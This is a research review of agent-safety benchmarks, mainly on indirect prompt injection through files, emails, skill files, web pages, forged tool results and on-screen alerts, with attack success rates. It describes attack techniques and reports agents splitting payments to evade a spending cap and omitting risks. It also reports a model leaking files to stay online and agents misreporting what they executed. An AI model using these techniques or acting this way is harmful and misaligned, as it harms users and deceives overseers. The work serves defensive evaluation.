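Real agents are more likely to face a performance target than a plan to replace them. *EAIR* (2026) put ten models in a simulated company with a $40 quarterly cap on payments to customers and a $20 limit on what an agent could approve alone. The agents exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs. In 47 of those, several agents made payments that were each within the individual limit but added up to more than $40.

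Stronger pressure to meet the target made only a small difference. Average payments rose from $62.83 under mild pressure to $71.96 under strong pressure, both well above the cap. The strong version changed the wording of the prompt, the consequences on the dashboard and the manager's warnings all at once, so the extra $9 can't be attributed to any one of them. Every run included some pressure, so the experiment also can't show how much of the overspending would have happened without it. The agents may instead have lost track of what their colleagues had spent.

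An agent can behave less safely when given an incentive to meet a goal than when explicitly told to meet it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests agents under both conditions. In one case, the agent reported risks accurately under the explicit instruction. Under the incentive, it found that an automatic check rejected reports containing words such as "penalties", but it did not point out that this conflicted with its duty to detect risks. A tester who used only explicit instructions would miss this failure. The proposed explanation is that an explicit instruction resembles the requests that models learn to refuse, while an incentive makes misconduct look like the solution to a problem.

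The answer format can also change a test's result. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes a model that had the goal of staying online for ten minutes and could protect it by sending confidential model files to an outsider. When the model had to choose between lettered options, it gave the harmful one a probability below 0.1% in all ten versions of the question. When it answered in words or with a tool call, it chose the harmful action in all ten samples of each format. A questionnaire about how an agent would behave under pressure could therefore be misleading.

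### Which studies isolate the role?

A study can attribute a difference in safety to an agent's role only if everything else stays the same. The table compares the main experiments on this point.

| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, characters | Persona and opening question | Harmful questions |
| Cao and colleagues, personas | Persona and the exchange that introduced it | Tasks and tools |
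| Zhou and colleagues, blackmail test | Persona in the system prompt | Blackmail scenario |
| Yildirim, disclosure | One sentence about the user | Biography, tasks and tools |
| Zhang and colleagues, threat and opportunity | Threat, opportunity or both | Industry and assigned job |
| Zhou and colleagues, SafePro sectors | Occupation, task, files and type of harm | Framework and tools |
| Zhang and colleagues, industries | Role, tasks, tools and details of the story | Types of threat |
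| Cartagena and Teixeira, GAP domains | Role, tools, data and forbidden actions | Structure of the prompts |

The persona experiments come closest to isolating the effect of a label. Yildirim's disclosure test has the cleanest design, although it changes the user's label, not the agent's. AM-Bench isolates the effects of pressure and temptation reasonably well when it adds or removes them within the same scenario. Its comparison of industries is much weaker, as are SafePro's sector results and GAP's domain results, because the work and the possible harms change along with the role. In ChatDev, the senior agents also act first, so the apparent effect of rank could be an effect of order.

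None of these experiments changes an agent's duties or authority while keeping its tasks and tools the same, so they can't show whether a pharmacy assistant is riskier than a legal assistant built on the same model.

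## How are attacks placed in an agent's working environment?

The experiments on roles changed an agent's label, its work or the pressure on it. A tester can instead change only what the agent reads while it works. The main technique is indirect prompt injection, which Kai Greshake and colleagues formalized in 2023. The first benchmarks to test tool-using agents against it followed a year later.

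### From planted text to unauthorized action

A planted instruction, such as the note in the pharmacy patient's record, has no effect until the agent opens the record for an ordinary task. The framework then returns the whole record as text, including the instruction.

When a tool returns text containing a planted instruction, the model has to work out whether to treat it as a command or as data. Software can keep the two in separate channels, but a language model receives both as one stream of words. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the attack to this lack of any formal way to tell instructions from data. Training models to give tool results the lowest priority makes a planted instruction less likely to work but doesn't rule it out.

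If the model treats the planted text as part of its job, it requests a tool call that its user never wanted, such as sending an email to a stranger. The framework accepts this as a valid request from an authorized agent and sends the email.

The attack can fail at any of these steps. The task may not require the field that holds the instruction, or the model may treat the instruction as ordinary content. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that found a request to give someone access to a smart lock and quoted it to the user as the text of a note. Another agent recognized a similar request as risky and would not act without the user's confirmation.

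An agent may also try to follow an attacker's instruction but fail because the instruction leaves out something the tool needs. About 30% of the attacker instructions that GPT-4 drafted for InjecAgent had this flaw. Zhan and colleagues repaired them, because otherwise a badly written attack would have made the agent look resistant.

### Pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal

InjecAgent and AgentDojo introduced the test design that most later benchmarks use, which combines a list of ordinary tasks with a separate list of attacker goals. InjecAgent combines 17 user tasks, each with a different tool that returns outside content, with 62 attacker goals to make 1,054 cases. Thirty of the goals harm the user directly, for example by moving money, and 32 steal private data. The planted instruction always goes in a field that an outsider could plausibly edit, such as the text of a review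 but not its star rating.

Zhan and colleagues tested 30 agents. GPT-4, prompted to alternate between reasoning and acting, carried out the attacker's goal in 24% of valid runs. Adding a stock phrase that demanded obedience raised this to 47%. A version of GPT-4 fine-tuned to call tools was much more resistant, with an attack success rate of about 7% with or without the phrase. For Claude 2, adding the phrase lowered the success rate from 11.4% to 3.4%, perhaps because it made the attack easier to recognize.

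InjecAgent starts after the agent has retrieved the planted text, so it can't show whether the agent would have found that text or finished the user's task. AgentDojo makes the agent do the whole job in a working simulation of an office workspace, a Slack chat server, a travel agency or a bank. Its first version combined tasks and goals within each environment:

$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629$$

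Each product is the number of user tasks times the number of attacker goals. The benchmark has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Researchers still use it for large comparisons, such as the comparison of 13 models in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026).

AgentDojo scores each run with short programs that inspect the environment afterwards. One checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another whether the attacker got what they wanted, such as a bank transfer. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a language model judge because a planted instruction that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

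Their main attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases overall and 92% in the Slack environment, where attackers control much of what the tools return. Using the correct names of the user and the model added only 1.9 percentage points, while a wrong name cut the rate to about 23%. More capable models were generally easier to attack, perhaps because weaker models often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they attempted it.

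Restricting the agent to the tools its task required reduced the rate to 7.5%. This defence fails when those tools are also enough to carry out the attack, as they were in 17% of the cases. The pharmacy assistant would have the same problem, since it needs email to contact patients.

### Did the agent read the attack?

Each AgentDojo task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, so AgentDojo can plant its instructions where the agent is known to look. An attacker in a real office may not know which of several hundred files the agent will open. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures exposure, meaning whether the agent ever read the planted instruction.

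APEX-Harm uses 15 professional tasks, five each from investment banking, law and management consulting. Each task has a shared workspace of 115 to 328 files, along with email, chat and a calendar. The attacker is an insider or collaborator who can write to shared locations. Most of the 24 attacker goals involve outsiders, such as emailing them a private key, while eight involve disclosing information to a coworker through a shared folder or calendar.

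Yang and colleagues built 180 attack cases from these tasks and ran each one once on 12 models. The table shows the averages across models. Where there are two figures, they come from two versions of the attack.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Exposure | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static prompt injection | Plants an instruction in a file, email, chat message or calendar event | 89% | 23% |
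| Static script injection | Plants a program and a text file telling the agent to run it | 88% | 29% |
| Dynamic prompt injection | Swaps a file during the run for one that leads to an instruction | 62% | 17% |
| Dynamic script injection | Swaps a file during the run for one that leads to a program | 49%, 58% | 20%, 25% |
| Task-specific script replacement | Replaces a program the user has asked the agent to run | – | 84%, 81% |
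| Generic script | Supplies a general-purpose program that the user asks the agent to run | – | 73% |

For attacks that work only if the agent reads the instruction, the attack success rate (ASR) is a product of two quantities:

$$\text{ASR} = \text{ER} \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{exposure})$$

The exposure rate (ER) is the share of runs in which the agent read the attacker's instruction. The attack success rate (ASR) can be low because the agent rarely read the instruction or because it rarely followed the instruction after reading it, and only the second reason shows resistance.

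Dynamic prompt injection never succeeded against GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3.8 Flash in 30 runs each, but Gemini read the planted instruction in 27 of its runs and Astra in only 5. Gemini's result is therefore much stronger evidence of resistance. An agent that obeyed 45% of the planted instructions it read would still obey none out of 5 about 5% of the time. To have the same chance of obeying none out of 27, an agent would have to obey only about 10% of them.

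Which model looks safer can also depend on how often each one reads the attack. The same attack succeeded in 4 of 30 runs against GPT-5.6 Luna and 11 of 30 against DeepSeek V4 Flash, but Luna read the instruction in only 4 runs, while DeepSeek read it in 29. The attack apparently succeeded every time Luna read the instruction, compared with 38% of the time for DeepSeek. Four runs are too few to rank the two models, and Luna did resist static prompt injection, which succeeded in only 1 of the 18 runs where Luna read it.

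Yang and colleagues treat low exposure as a sign of robustness. An agent that opens only relevant files gives attackers fewer chances, but an agent can also avoid exposure by doing less work. Luna had the lowest exposure and the lowest task score, about half the average. Astra had the second-lowest exposure, and these two were the only models run at a low reasoning setting. A pharmacy that chose a higher setting might get better work from its assistant but also expose it to more planted text.

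### Scripts, and correct work that hides an attack

The next table combines the published results into two groups. Planted attacks rely on the agent finding something in the workspace. In script attacks, the user asks the agent to run a program without knowing that the attacker controls it. The task score is the average share of the grading criteria that the agent's work met.

| Model | Exposure to planted attacks | Planted attacks that succeeded | User-requested scripts that succeeded | Task score |
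|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83% | 6% | 12% | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73% | 0% | 60% | 0.77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 0% | 85% | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89% | 13% | 73% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33% | 13% | 98% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 86% | 29% | 78% | 0.84 |
| Kimi K3 | 75% | 33% | 73% | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 33% | 77% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71% | 28% | 100% | 0.78 |
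| GLM 5.3 Flash | 81% | 42% | 87% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68% | 36% | 100% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 77% | 43% | 88% | 0.79 |

Static script injection also uses a program, but it succeeded in only 29% of runs, not far above the 23% for a planted instruction, so the user's request seems to account for most of the difference. When someone with authority tells the agent to run a program, the agent has little reason to question whether it should. Its mistake is not checking what the program does. General permission to follow instructions found in files had a much smaller effect. Dynamic script injection succeeded in 25% of runs with that permission and 20% without it.

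Agents resisted attacks better when they could read a program's source code. Against GPT-5.6 Terra, static script injection succeeded in one of five runs with a readable script and in four of five with each of two compiled formats. But reading the code helps only if the agent does it before running the program. In one run, Opus 5 requested a program's code and ran the program in the same step, so its warning came too late.

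Some of the programs stopped with an error and asked for more information, such as the identifier of an email containing a one-time password. Several agents searched the mailbox for the identifier and supplied it, treating the request as a technical problem to solve.

The agent's finished work often gave no sign of the attack. In one legal task, Opus 5 ran a program that posted the attacker's link in a company chat, then displayed a message saying the program was unavailable. Opus concluded that the program had done nothing, wrote the analysis itself and received full marks. Across all the attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best task score but performed the attacker's action in 33% of runs.

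Poor work doesn't show that an attack succeeded either. In another task, Opus refused to run a malicious program and scored zero on the work itself. The agent's own account can also be wrong. Sonnet 5 told a user that it had not executed a program's hidden email function, but the mailbox contained the forwarded message. The tester therefore has to check the mailbox, the chat and the files as well as the deliverable.

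### Trust in the channel

Where an attacker plants text may affect how readily an agent accepts it. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with personal agents that can read a user's files, send email and run code. The benchmark covers five kinds of work: software engineering, finance, health care administration, law and computer infrastructure. In each, the attacker uses a skill file containing standing procedures for the agent, an email that appears to come from a colleague, or an outside web page. There are eight cases for each combination of work and channel, or 120 in total.

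Each case is a conversation of up to 64 turns. The agent does ordinary work for the first 45 turns, then encounters the planted material. The user's later requests for reports and emails give the agent chances to do harm. Wei and colleagues ran every case three times and used the majority result. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action. The table shows the results in the OpenClaw framework.

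| Model | All cases | Web page | Email | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.8% | 45.0% | 60.0% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |

Attacks in skill files succeeded most often and attacks in web pages least often against all five models. Wei and colleagues attribute this to trust, because agents treat skill files as operating procedures but often check web pages against local files. The attack texts also differed between channels, so trust is not the only possible cause. The researchers revised the attacks repeatedly until they worked on leading models. Web attacks went through 23 rounds and still did worst, so the revision probably didn't create the gap, but it means the success rates describe polished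 attacks rather than typical ones.

Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials to an unauthorized address or destroyed files, while GPT-5.1 did each in about 60% of cases. There were only about 15 cases of each kind, so Sonnet's true rate could still be well above zero. Sonnet did leak sensitive data in 65% of the cases designed to make it do so, often by including the data in a document the user had requested.

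A smaller experiment isolates the effect of trust better because it kept the same attack and changed only how the workspace identified colleagues. When the workspace used names that matched the sender of the planted email, Sonnet 4.6 leaked all 40 secrets across eight cases. When the workspace used job titles instead, the model leaked 19. The model seems to have treated a familiar name as proof of identity, which is risky because senders can forge names.

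*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) varied how much of the agent the attacker controls. Its agents handle food delivery, in-store purchases and travel bookings, and must follow 15 safety rules, such as never ordering food that contains a customer's known allergen. It has 750 tasks, 50 for each combination of the three services and five attack locations. Average success rates for the seven models ranged from about 25% to 60%. The next table covers the delivery tasks.

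| What the attacker controls | Average success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 20% | 4–42% |
| The environment, such as a product listing | 11% | 4–16% |
| The agent's memory | 56% | 22–74% |
| Results from routine tools, such as an order confirmation | 74% | 44–100% |
| The system prompt | 69% | 44–86% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the danger grows with the attacker's access. The results broadly support this, but forged tool results were slightly more effective than altered system prompts, even though altering a system prompt requires more access. The attacks on memory and the system prompt also usually involved a malicious request from the user, so the attacker controlled two channels.

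Attacks succeeded 11% of the time when placed in a product listing and 74% when placed in an order confirmation, although both reach the model as tool results. The agents may trust their own order system more than a seller's description. It could also explain part of the gap that an agent always receives the result of its own order but has to come across the planted listing among others. The success rates don't show how much each explanation contributes. In some of the forged results, a false error also blocked the order until the agent complied, which gave it another reason to obey.

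Writing the relevant safety rules into the system prompt cut the attack success rate from 20% to 5% for malicious requests and from 11% to 4% for listings. Forged tool results still succeeded in 45% of tasks and altered system prompts in 43%. Longer reasoning made the system-prompt attacks more successful, by up to 42 percentage points, in all four models tested with both shorter and longer reasoning. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model uses the extra reasoning to justify obeying a source it already trusts. Longer reasoning had a smaller effect on attacks through listings and sometimes made them less successful.

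These rates are not comparable with ClawSafety's, because Risky-Bench also counts attempted violations that fail. Zheng and colleagues report that the ranking of models stayed the same when a different model played the customer, but their figures show GPT-4.1 moving from fourth most vulnerable to second.

### Fit with the task

Zhan and colleagues found that attack success in InjecAgent was more strongly associated with the user's task than with the attacker's goal. For directly harmful attacks, Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was 0.28 for the user's task and 0.18 for the attacker's goal. Attacks worked better in fields that can hold almost any text, such as the body of a tweet, than in narrow ones, such as the name of a calendar event. This is probably because an instruction stands out less among varied text, but InjecAgent has only 17 user tasks,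 so other differences between them could also matter.

In APEX-Harm, Yang and colleagues tested placement more directly by comparing a new file named after the task with an instruction inserted into an existing document. For the existing documents, they gave the attacker the user's full request and a record of one earlier run, so the attacker could choose a file the agent had opened before. Even so, agents opened the part containing the instruction in only 20% to 60% of later runs, while they read the new file in 85% to 95%.

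Attacks in the new file also succeeded more often once the agent read them. Across the two models tested, 25 of the 36 runs in which the agent read the file ended in a successful attack, compared with 4 of 29 for the existing documents. An instruction presented as preparation for the current task apparently looks more legitimate to the agent than one in a document written for another purpose.

Knowing a few keywords from the user's request helped attackers less. In 80 runs on four models, a file with task-specific keywords led to 42 successful attacks, compared with 38 for a generic file. More agents read the keyword version, but about 55% of the agents that read each version followed its instruction. The keywords seem to have helped agents find the file without making its instruction more convincing.

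The requested action has to fit the work too. In a separate comparison, static prompt injection got DeepSeek V4 Flash to disclose information inside the company in 15 of 16 runs, but outside it in only 1 of 14. The corresponding counts for GPT-5.6 Terra were 12 of 16 and 3 of 14. In one run, DeepSeek reasoned that saving a client's code to a shared folder was harmless, although a coworker with no right to the code could open the folder. A pharmacy assistant might similarly refuse to email a record to a stranger but copy it into a folder that the whole staff can open.

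ClawSafety includes some suggestive cases of the same kind. An email from the treasurer, who would normally make such a request, got an agent to reveal data, while one from the higher-ranking chief financial officer did not. In another comparison, Sonnet 4.6 recognized two web pages as attacks when they told it to change a record, but it accepted a page that only reported a false discrepancy, and it repeated the claim in its own report. Wei and colleagues conclude that statements bypass defences that commands trigger. Three cases on one model can't establish a general rule, but they show that a filter that looks only for commands could miss an attack. For example, a false lab result in a patient's record could change a prescription without giving the assistant any instruction.

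### How much access is realistic?

An attacker who can rewrite a system prompt or run a program on a company's shared drive may not seem to need the agent. If testers assume that much access, their results could exaggerate the risk to ordinary users.

Yang and colleagues address this objection for their dynamic attacks, which require a background program that watches and changes shared files. They chose only goals for which the attacker needs the agent's information or privileges. The program can't see the user's request, open protected files or use the victim's email account, but the agent can. The agent may also produce something new and valuable, such as a confidential company valuation.

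This explains why such an attacker would want to use the agent, but not how often a real insider could run the background program. Even with the extra access, dynamic prompt injection succeeded less often than planting files in advance, though it required no knowledge of the task.

Risky-Bench reports each level of access separately, so readers can ignore attacks that their own opponents could not carry out. Zheng and colleagues describe the attacker in WASP, who controls only part of the environment, as more realistic than those in some earlier tests. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest limiting the length or format of planted text to make AgentDojo's attackers more realistic.

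ClawSafety's stated threat model limits the attacker to one channel and rules out changes to the model, framework or system prompt, but some of its email attacks needed more access than that. Agents compared a false payment detail with other records and rejected it, so Wei and colleagues planted supporting evidence elsewhere in the workspace until the records agreed. An outsider who could only send email would have had only the version that failed.

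The right test therefore depends on who can write to the agent's environment. For a pharmacy worried about forged intake forms, Risky-Bench's product listings are more relevant than its altered system prompts. If the pharmacy also installs skill files written by strangers, ClawSafety's results for skill files are more relevant.

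## How much does one model's safety vary between frameworks and interfaces?

A company building a pharmacy assistant may choose its model partly for its published safety scores. It then puts the model into a framework and gives it an interface through which to see and act on its environment, such as a command line, a web browser or a picture of a screen. The published scores probably come from a different framework, and perhaps a different interface. Researchers who kept the model the same and changed its framework or interface have found differences in safety as large as those between the best and worst models.

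### The same models in three frameworks

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) ran six models in three frameworks: Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent; OpenClaw, the open-source framework used in ClawSafety; and IFlow, which organizes multi-step work. A typical case gives the agent a failing program and an incomplete file, and asks it to find the fault and fill in the blanks. Each step looks like ordinary debugging, but completing the file requires producing something harmful. A language model then read the agent's whole trajectory and judged whether it was harmful. Each framework ran with its default prompts and no added safety instructions.

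| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | IFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.4% | 24.1% | 80.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 24.6% | 71.1% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 57.8% | 64.1% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 65.6% | 63.0% | 82.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 78.3% | 50.0% | 84.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 82.9% | 70.8% | 89.0% |

K2 has the second-lowest attack success rate in Claude Code and the highest in the other two frameworks. A company choosing between the two Kimi models by attack success rate would pick K2 if it used Claude Code and K2.5 if it used OpenClaw. The percentages are consistent with about 1,000 cases for each combination, so chance could explain only a few points of difference.

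Feng and colleagues illustrate the variation between frameworks with Qwen2.5-Coder, whose attack success rates differ by 17 percentage points. That is the smallest spread of the six models, and Kimi K2's is 65 points. Attacks succeed more often in OpenClaw than in Claude Code for only three of the six models, although the paper describes the difference as consistent, and the average rates are close, at 57% and 55%. IFlow was the riskiest framework for every model, with an average rate of 83%.

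A low rate can also mean that a model could not operate the framework. A seventh model, Qwen3-32B, behaved harmfully in 59% of cases in OpenClaw and 82% in IFlow, but in only 0% to 2% in Claude Code for every attack strategy, according to results reported only in an appendix. The model probably failed to use Claude Code's tools, since it is unlikely to be almost perfectly safe in that framework alone. The same problem might explain part of the low rates for Kimi K2 and Qwen2.5-72B, but AgentHazard has no harmless tasks to test whether the models could use the tools.

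For Qwen2.5-Coder, the judge also scored partial runs. After one step, Claude Code had the highest rate of harm, at 34%, compared with 30% for OpenClaw and 23% for IFlow. After three steps, the rate was 45% for Claude Code and 68% for both OpenClaw and IFlow. This suggests that the frameworks differed mainly in whether the agent kept going after the first step. The size of the gap between frameworks is uncertain, because Claude Code's final rate is 43% in this analysis but 58% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

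### Safer without doing less work

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also scores agents on the user's task, so its results can show whether an agent looks safe only because it gets little done. It has 155 cases in which the user's request is harmless and the attack is in a skill file or the materials around it. In one case, a planted note claims that someone has already reviewed certain mismatched bank details, and an agent that relies on the note leaves fraudulent invoices out of its report. Each case has its own program that inspects the files the agent produces.

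The researchers tested nine combinations of model and framework, but only two of the models ran in more than one framework.

| Model | Framework | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | Codex | 50.3% | 36.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 33.5% | 37.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Codex | 33.5% | 17.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Claude Code | 34.2% | 20.6% |

Successful attacks on GLM-5.1 fell from 78 to 52 when it was moved from Codex, OpenAI's command-line agent, to Claude Code. If the runs were independent, a gap this wide would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time. GLM also completed slightly more of the users' tasks in Claude Code, so it did not become safer by doing less. The same move changed MiniMax's total by only one, so any safety ranking of the two frameworks has to specify the model.

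The model matters too. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 15.5%, but ran only in Claude Code. GLM and MiniMax both had rates of about 34% in that framework, so Claude Code alone can't explain Opus's result.

### How a framework can change the outcome

In the agent loop, the framework supplies much of the system prompt $s$ and the function $h$ that carries out actions. Changing the framework therefore changes both what the model reads and what its actions do.

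The default prompt alone could explain a gap as wide as the ones in AgentHazard. In the GAP benchmark, rewording the system prompt changed GPT-5.2's share of safe runs by 57 percentage points, with the same tools and requests.

Tool routing is the way a framework describes its tools to the model, reads the model's requests and returns the results. If a model writes its requests in a form the framework can't read, the tools don't run, which may be what went wrong with Qwen3-32B. Routing can also expose an agent to particular attacks. AgentHazard includes attacks hidden in build and installation scripts, which run automatically during normal development. Averaged over the six models, these attacks succeeded in 54% of cases in Claude Code and 68% in OpenClaw, although the two frameworks had similar success rates across all attacks. Feng and colleagues suspect that OpenClaw's routing explains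 the difference.

Permissions determine which requests the software carries out. One framework may run any command immediately, while another asks the user first or confines the agent to one folder. In AgentHazard, OpenClaw ran in isolated containers and Claude Code in restricted shell sessions, so the same command might have worked in one and failed in the other. The model's provider can also stop a run. In SkillSafetyBench, a provider's filter halted some runs of GPT-5.5 in Codex as possible cybersecurity risks. The benchmark recorded that no attack had occurred in those runs, although the model itself may have been no more careful.

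Neither study isolates these causes. To do that, a tester would change only the prompt in one framework, or run the same prompt and tools under two sets of permissions. Jin and colleagues came closest when they tested defences on 60 of their cases. Written rules about which sources to trust made Codex safer, but it completed fewer tasks. In Claude Code, software that intercepted risky tool calls blocked several, but the overall attack success rate did not fall. Each defence ran in only one framework, so these results are weak evidence that prompts matter more than blocking.

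### Web pages, documents and screens

An agent's interface can vary as well as its framework. *MMA-SafetyBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models by showing them forged alerts, dialogs and stamps while they worked on web pages, documents, desktop computers, phones and videos. On a phone, for example, the image might contain a warning of system failure with a reset button. This is a visual form of indirect prompt injection. The table gives the average attack success rate across the nine models under three system prompts.

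| Interface | Default prompt | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 43.0% | 37.7% | 12.5% |
| Documents | 48.9% | 45.3% | 14.1% |
| Mobile | 51.2% | 46.5% | 15.1% |
| Desktop | 63.7% | 59.2% | 30.1% |
| Video | 69.2% | 64.3% | 25.9% |

The default prompts contained instructions that left agents open to the attacks. The phone prompt told the agent to handle urgent dialogs immediately, without asking the user for permission, and the document prompt told it to comply with administrative notices. An agent that obeys a forged notice under such a prompt is partly following its developer's instructions.

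The neutral prompt removed these orders and told the agent to treat what it saw as evidence, not as instructions with higher priority. But the average rate fell only from 55.2% to 50.6%, so the default prompts were not the main reason the attacks worked. Llama 3.2's rate on the desktop rose from 14% to 36%, perhaps because the simpler prompt helped a weak model produce a usable click.

The neutral prompt also makes it fairer to compare web and desktop agents, because both received the same text. The gap between them was still 21 points. However, the tasks and forged alerts differed, and the 209 desktop attacks came from only 42 tasks, so a few unusual tasks could have had a large effect.

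Differences in scoring make the other comparisons less reliable. On the web, desktop and phone, an attack counted as successful if the model chose a point inside the forged button, whether or not anything would have happened next. For documents and video, the model's answer had to do what the attacker wanted. Some of the apparent safety on screens is due to poor aim, because an agent could fall for an alert but miss the button. In one desktop run, the model wrote that it would click "AUTHORIZE" and then picked a spot outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's attack success rate on the desktop was 43%, but it either followed the forged alert or failed at its own task in 79% of runs.

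The interface also changes which model looks safer. Under the default prompts, forged instructions in documents succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 58% of cases and against Gemini 3 Pro in 21%. On the desktop, the rates were 43% for Claude and 74% for Gemini. For a pharmacy, comparing the two models on scanned prescriptions would be a poor guide to which one should operate its ordering software.

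The safety prompt told agents to refuse malicious or illegal activity and gave that rule priority over later instructions. It lowered the rate for every model on every interface, and the average fell to 19.5%. Measuring its effect on harmless tasks would need a separate test.

### Agents with a robot arm

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tests coding agents with an interface that can do physical damage. The agent sees a scene through cameras and writes code that moves a robot arm. The 36 tasks include harmless requests that are dangerous in a particular scene, openly malicious requests, and instructions planted in emails or in the robot's software. Three OpenAI models ran in Codex, mostly in simulation. The table shows how often each model reached an unsafe outcome.

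| Model and reasoning effort | Harmless request, dangerous scene | Malicious request | Planted instruction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 71% | 50% | 91% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 76% | 63% | 82% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 94% | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 86% | 82% | 91% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 82% | 71% | 82% | 80% |

No model refused a task or asked for confirmation in any run, so every run that ended safely was one in which the agent tried the task and failed. The differences between rows therefore reflect the agents' ability to complete the tasks rather than their willingness to try. Astra already attempted every task at the lowest reasoning setting, and its overall rate rose from 72% to 94% with more reasoning because it became better at using the arm.

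Some failures depended on what the agent saw. When asked to wipe an object, it rubbed a bare computer memory module with a visibly wet tissue. The request contained no warning, so a text-only test would have missed the danger. Sun and Zhang ran this task and four others once each on a real robot arm, and all five ended in the harmful outcome.

The arm can also get around a framework's permissions. In one scenario, a planted email contains a request for the agent to press Enter while an installation dialog for malicious software is open on a nearby computer. Codex might require the user's approval before running an installer, but pressing the key with a robot finger bypasses that check.

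In the robot tasks, planted instructions worked against Astra in 9 or 10 of 11 cases. Planted attacks had failed against the same model in APEX-Harm, partly because it often didn't read them, whereas every robot task required the agent to read the planted text. The requested actions also differed. One email claimed that a joint could turn only 40 degrees, which looks like a technical correction. The agent that believed it cut the limit in the robot's settings from 320 degrees to 40.

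The study didn't test its tasks without the robot arm or in a second framework, so it can't show how much the robot interface itself reduced safety. Also, several of the malicious requests were for offensive drawings, which are much less serious than an electrical fire.

### Attack rates from a developer

Anthropic publishes attack success rates by interface for its own models. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. On a graphical user interface, where the agent works through windows and buttons, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

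Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, covers more models and adds browsers. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning turned on, first without safeguards and then with them.

| Model | Coding | GUI | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 0.54% → 0.25% | 3.70% → 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 7.14% → 5.11% | 31.5% → 0.08% |
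| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% → 0.09% | 2.25% → 1.46% | 0.93% → 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% | 0.82% → 0.46% | 29.7% → 0% |

Without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about 66 times as often in a browser as in coding. Mythos 5 was safer than Sonnet 5 on a GUI but far less safe in a browser. Turning off reasoning in Opus 4.8 raised the attack success rate in coding from 7% to 17% but lowered it in the browser from 32% to 18%.

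The safeguards are software around the model. In all three settings, they include probes that check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The browser tests also used a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. With these safeguards on, the four models were almost indistinguishable in the browser, although their attack success rates without them had ranged from 1% to 32%. For a pharmacy whose assistant works in a browser, turning on the safeguards would matter more than choosing among these models.

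These tests don't isolate the effect of the interface, because the attacks came from different sources. Professional testers wrote the browser attacks, while an automated attacker that adapts to its targets produced the coding and GUI attacks. It had practised on earlier models for the coding tests but attacked the GUI cases directly. Anthropic also gave it far more chances than an outsider would usually get.

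Anthropic compares its models with other developers' models using a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with government institutes and model developers. In the July results, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included additional safeguards. These are overall rates, so they don't show how much attack success against a competitor's model varies between interfaces.

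Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) breaks down that model's result on the same benchmark. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time on a GUI, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with other tools. But in about half of the coding runs, a classifier detected possible cybersecurity content and the service passed the request to Opus 4.8. An evaluation of one product may therefore measure two models, though the fallback probably didn't distort this score, because attacks were about equally rare with and without it.

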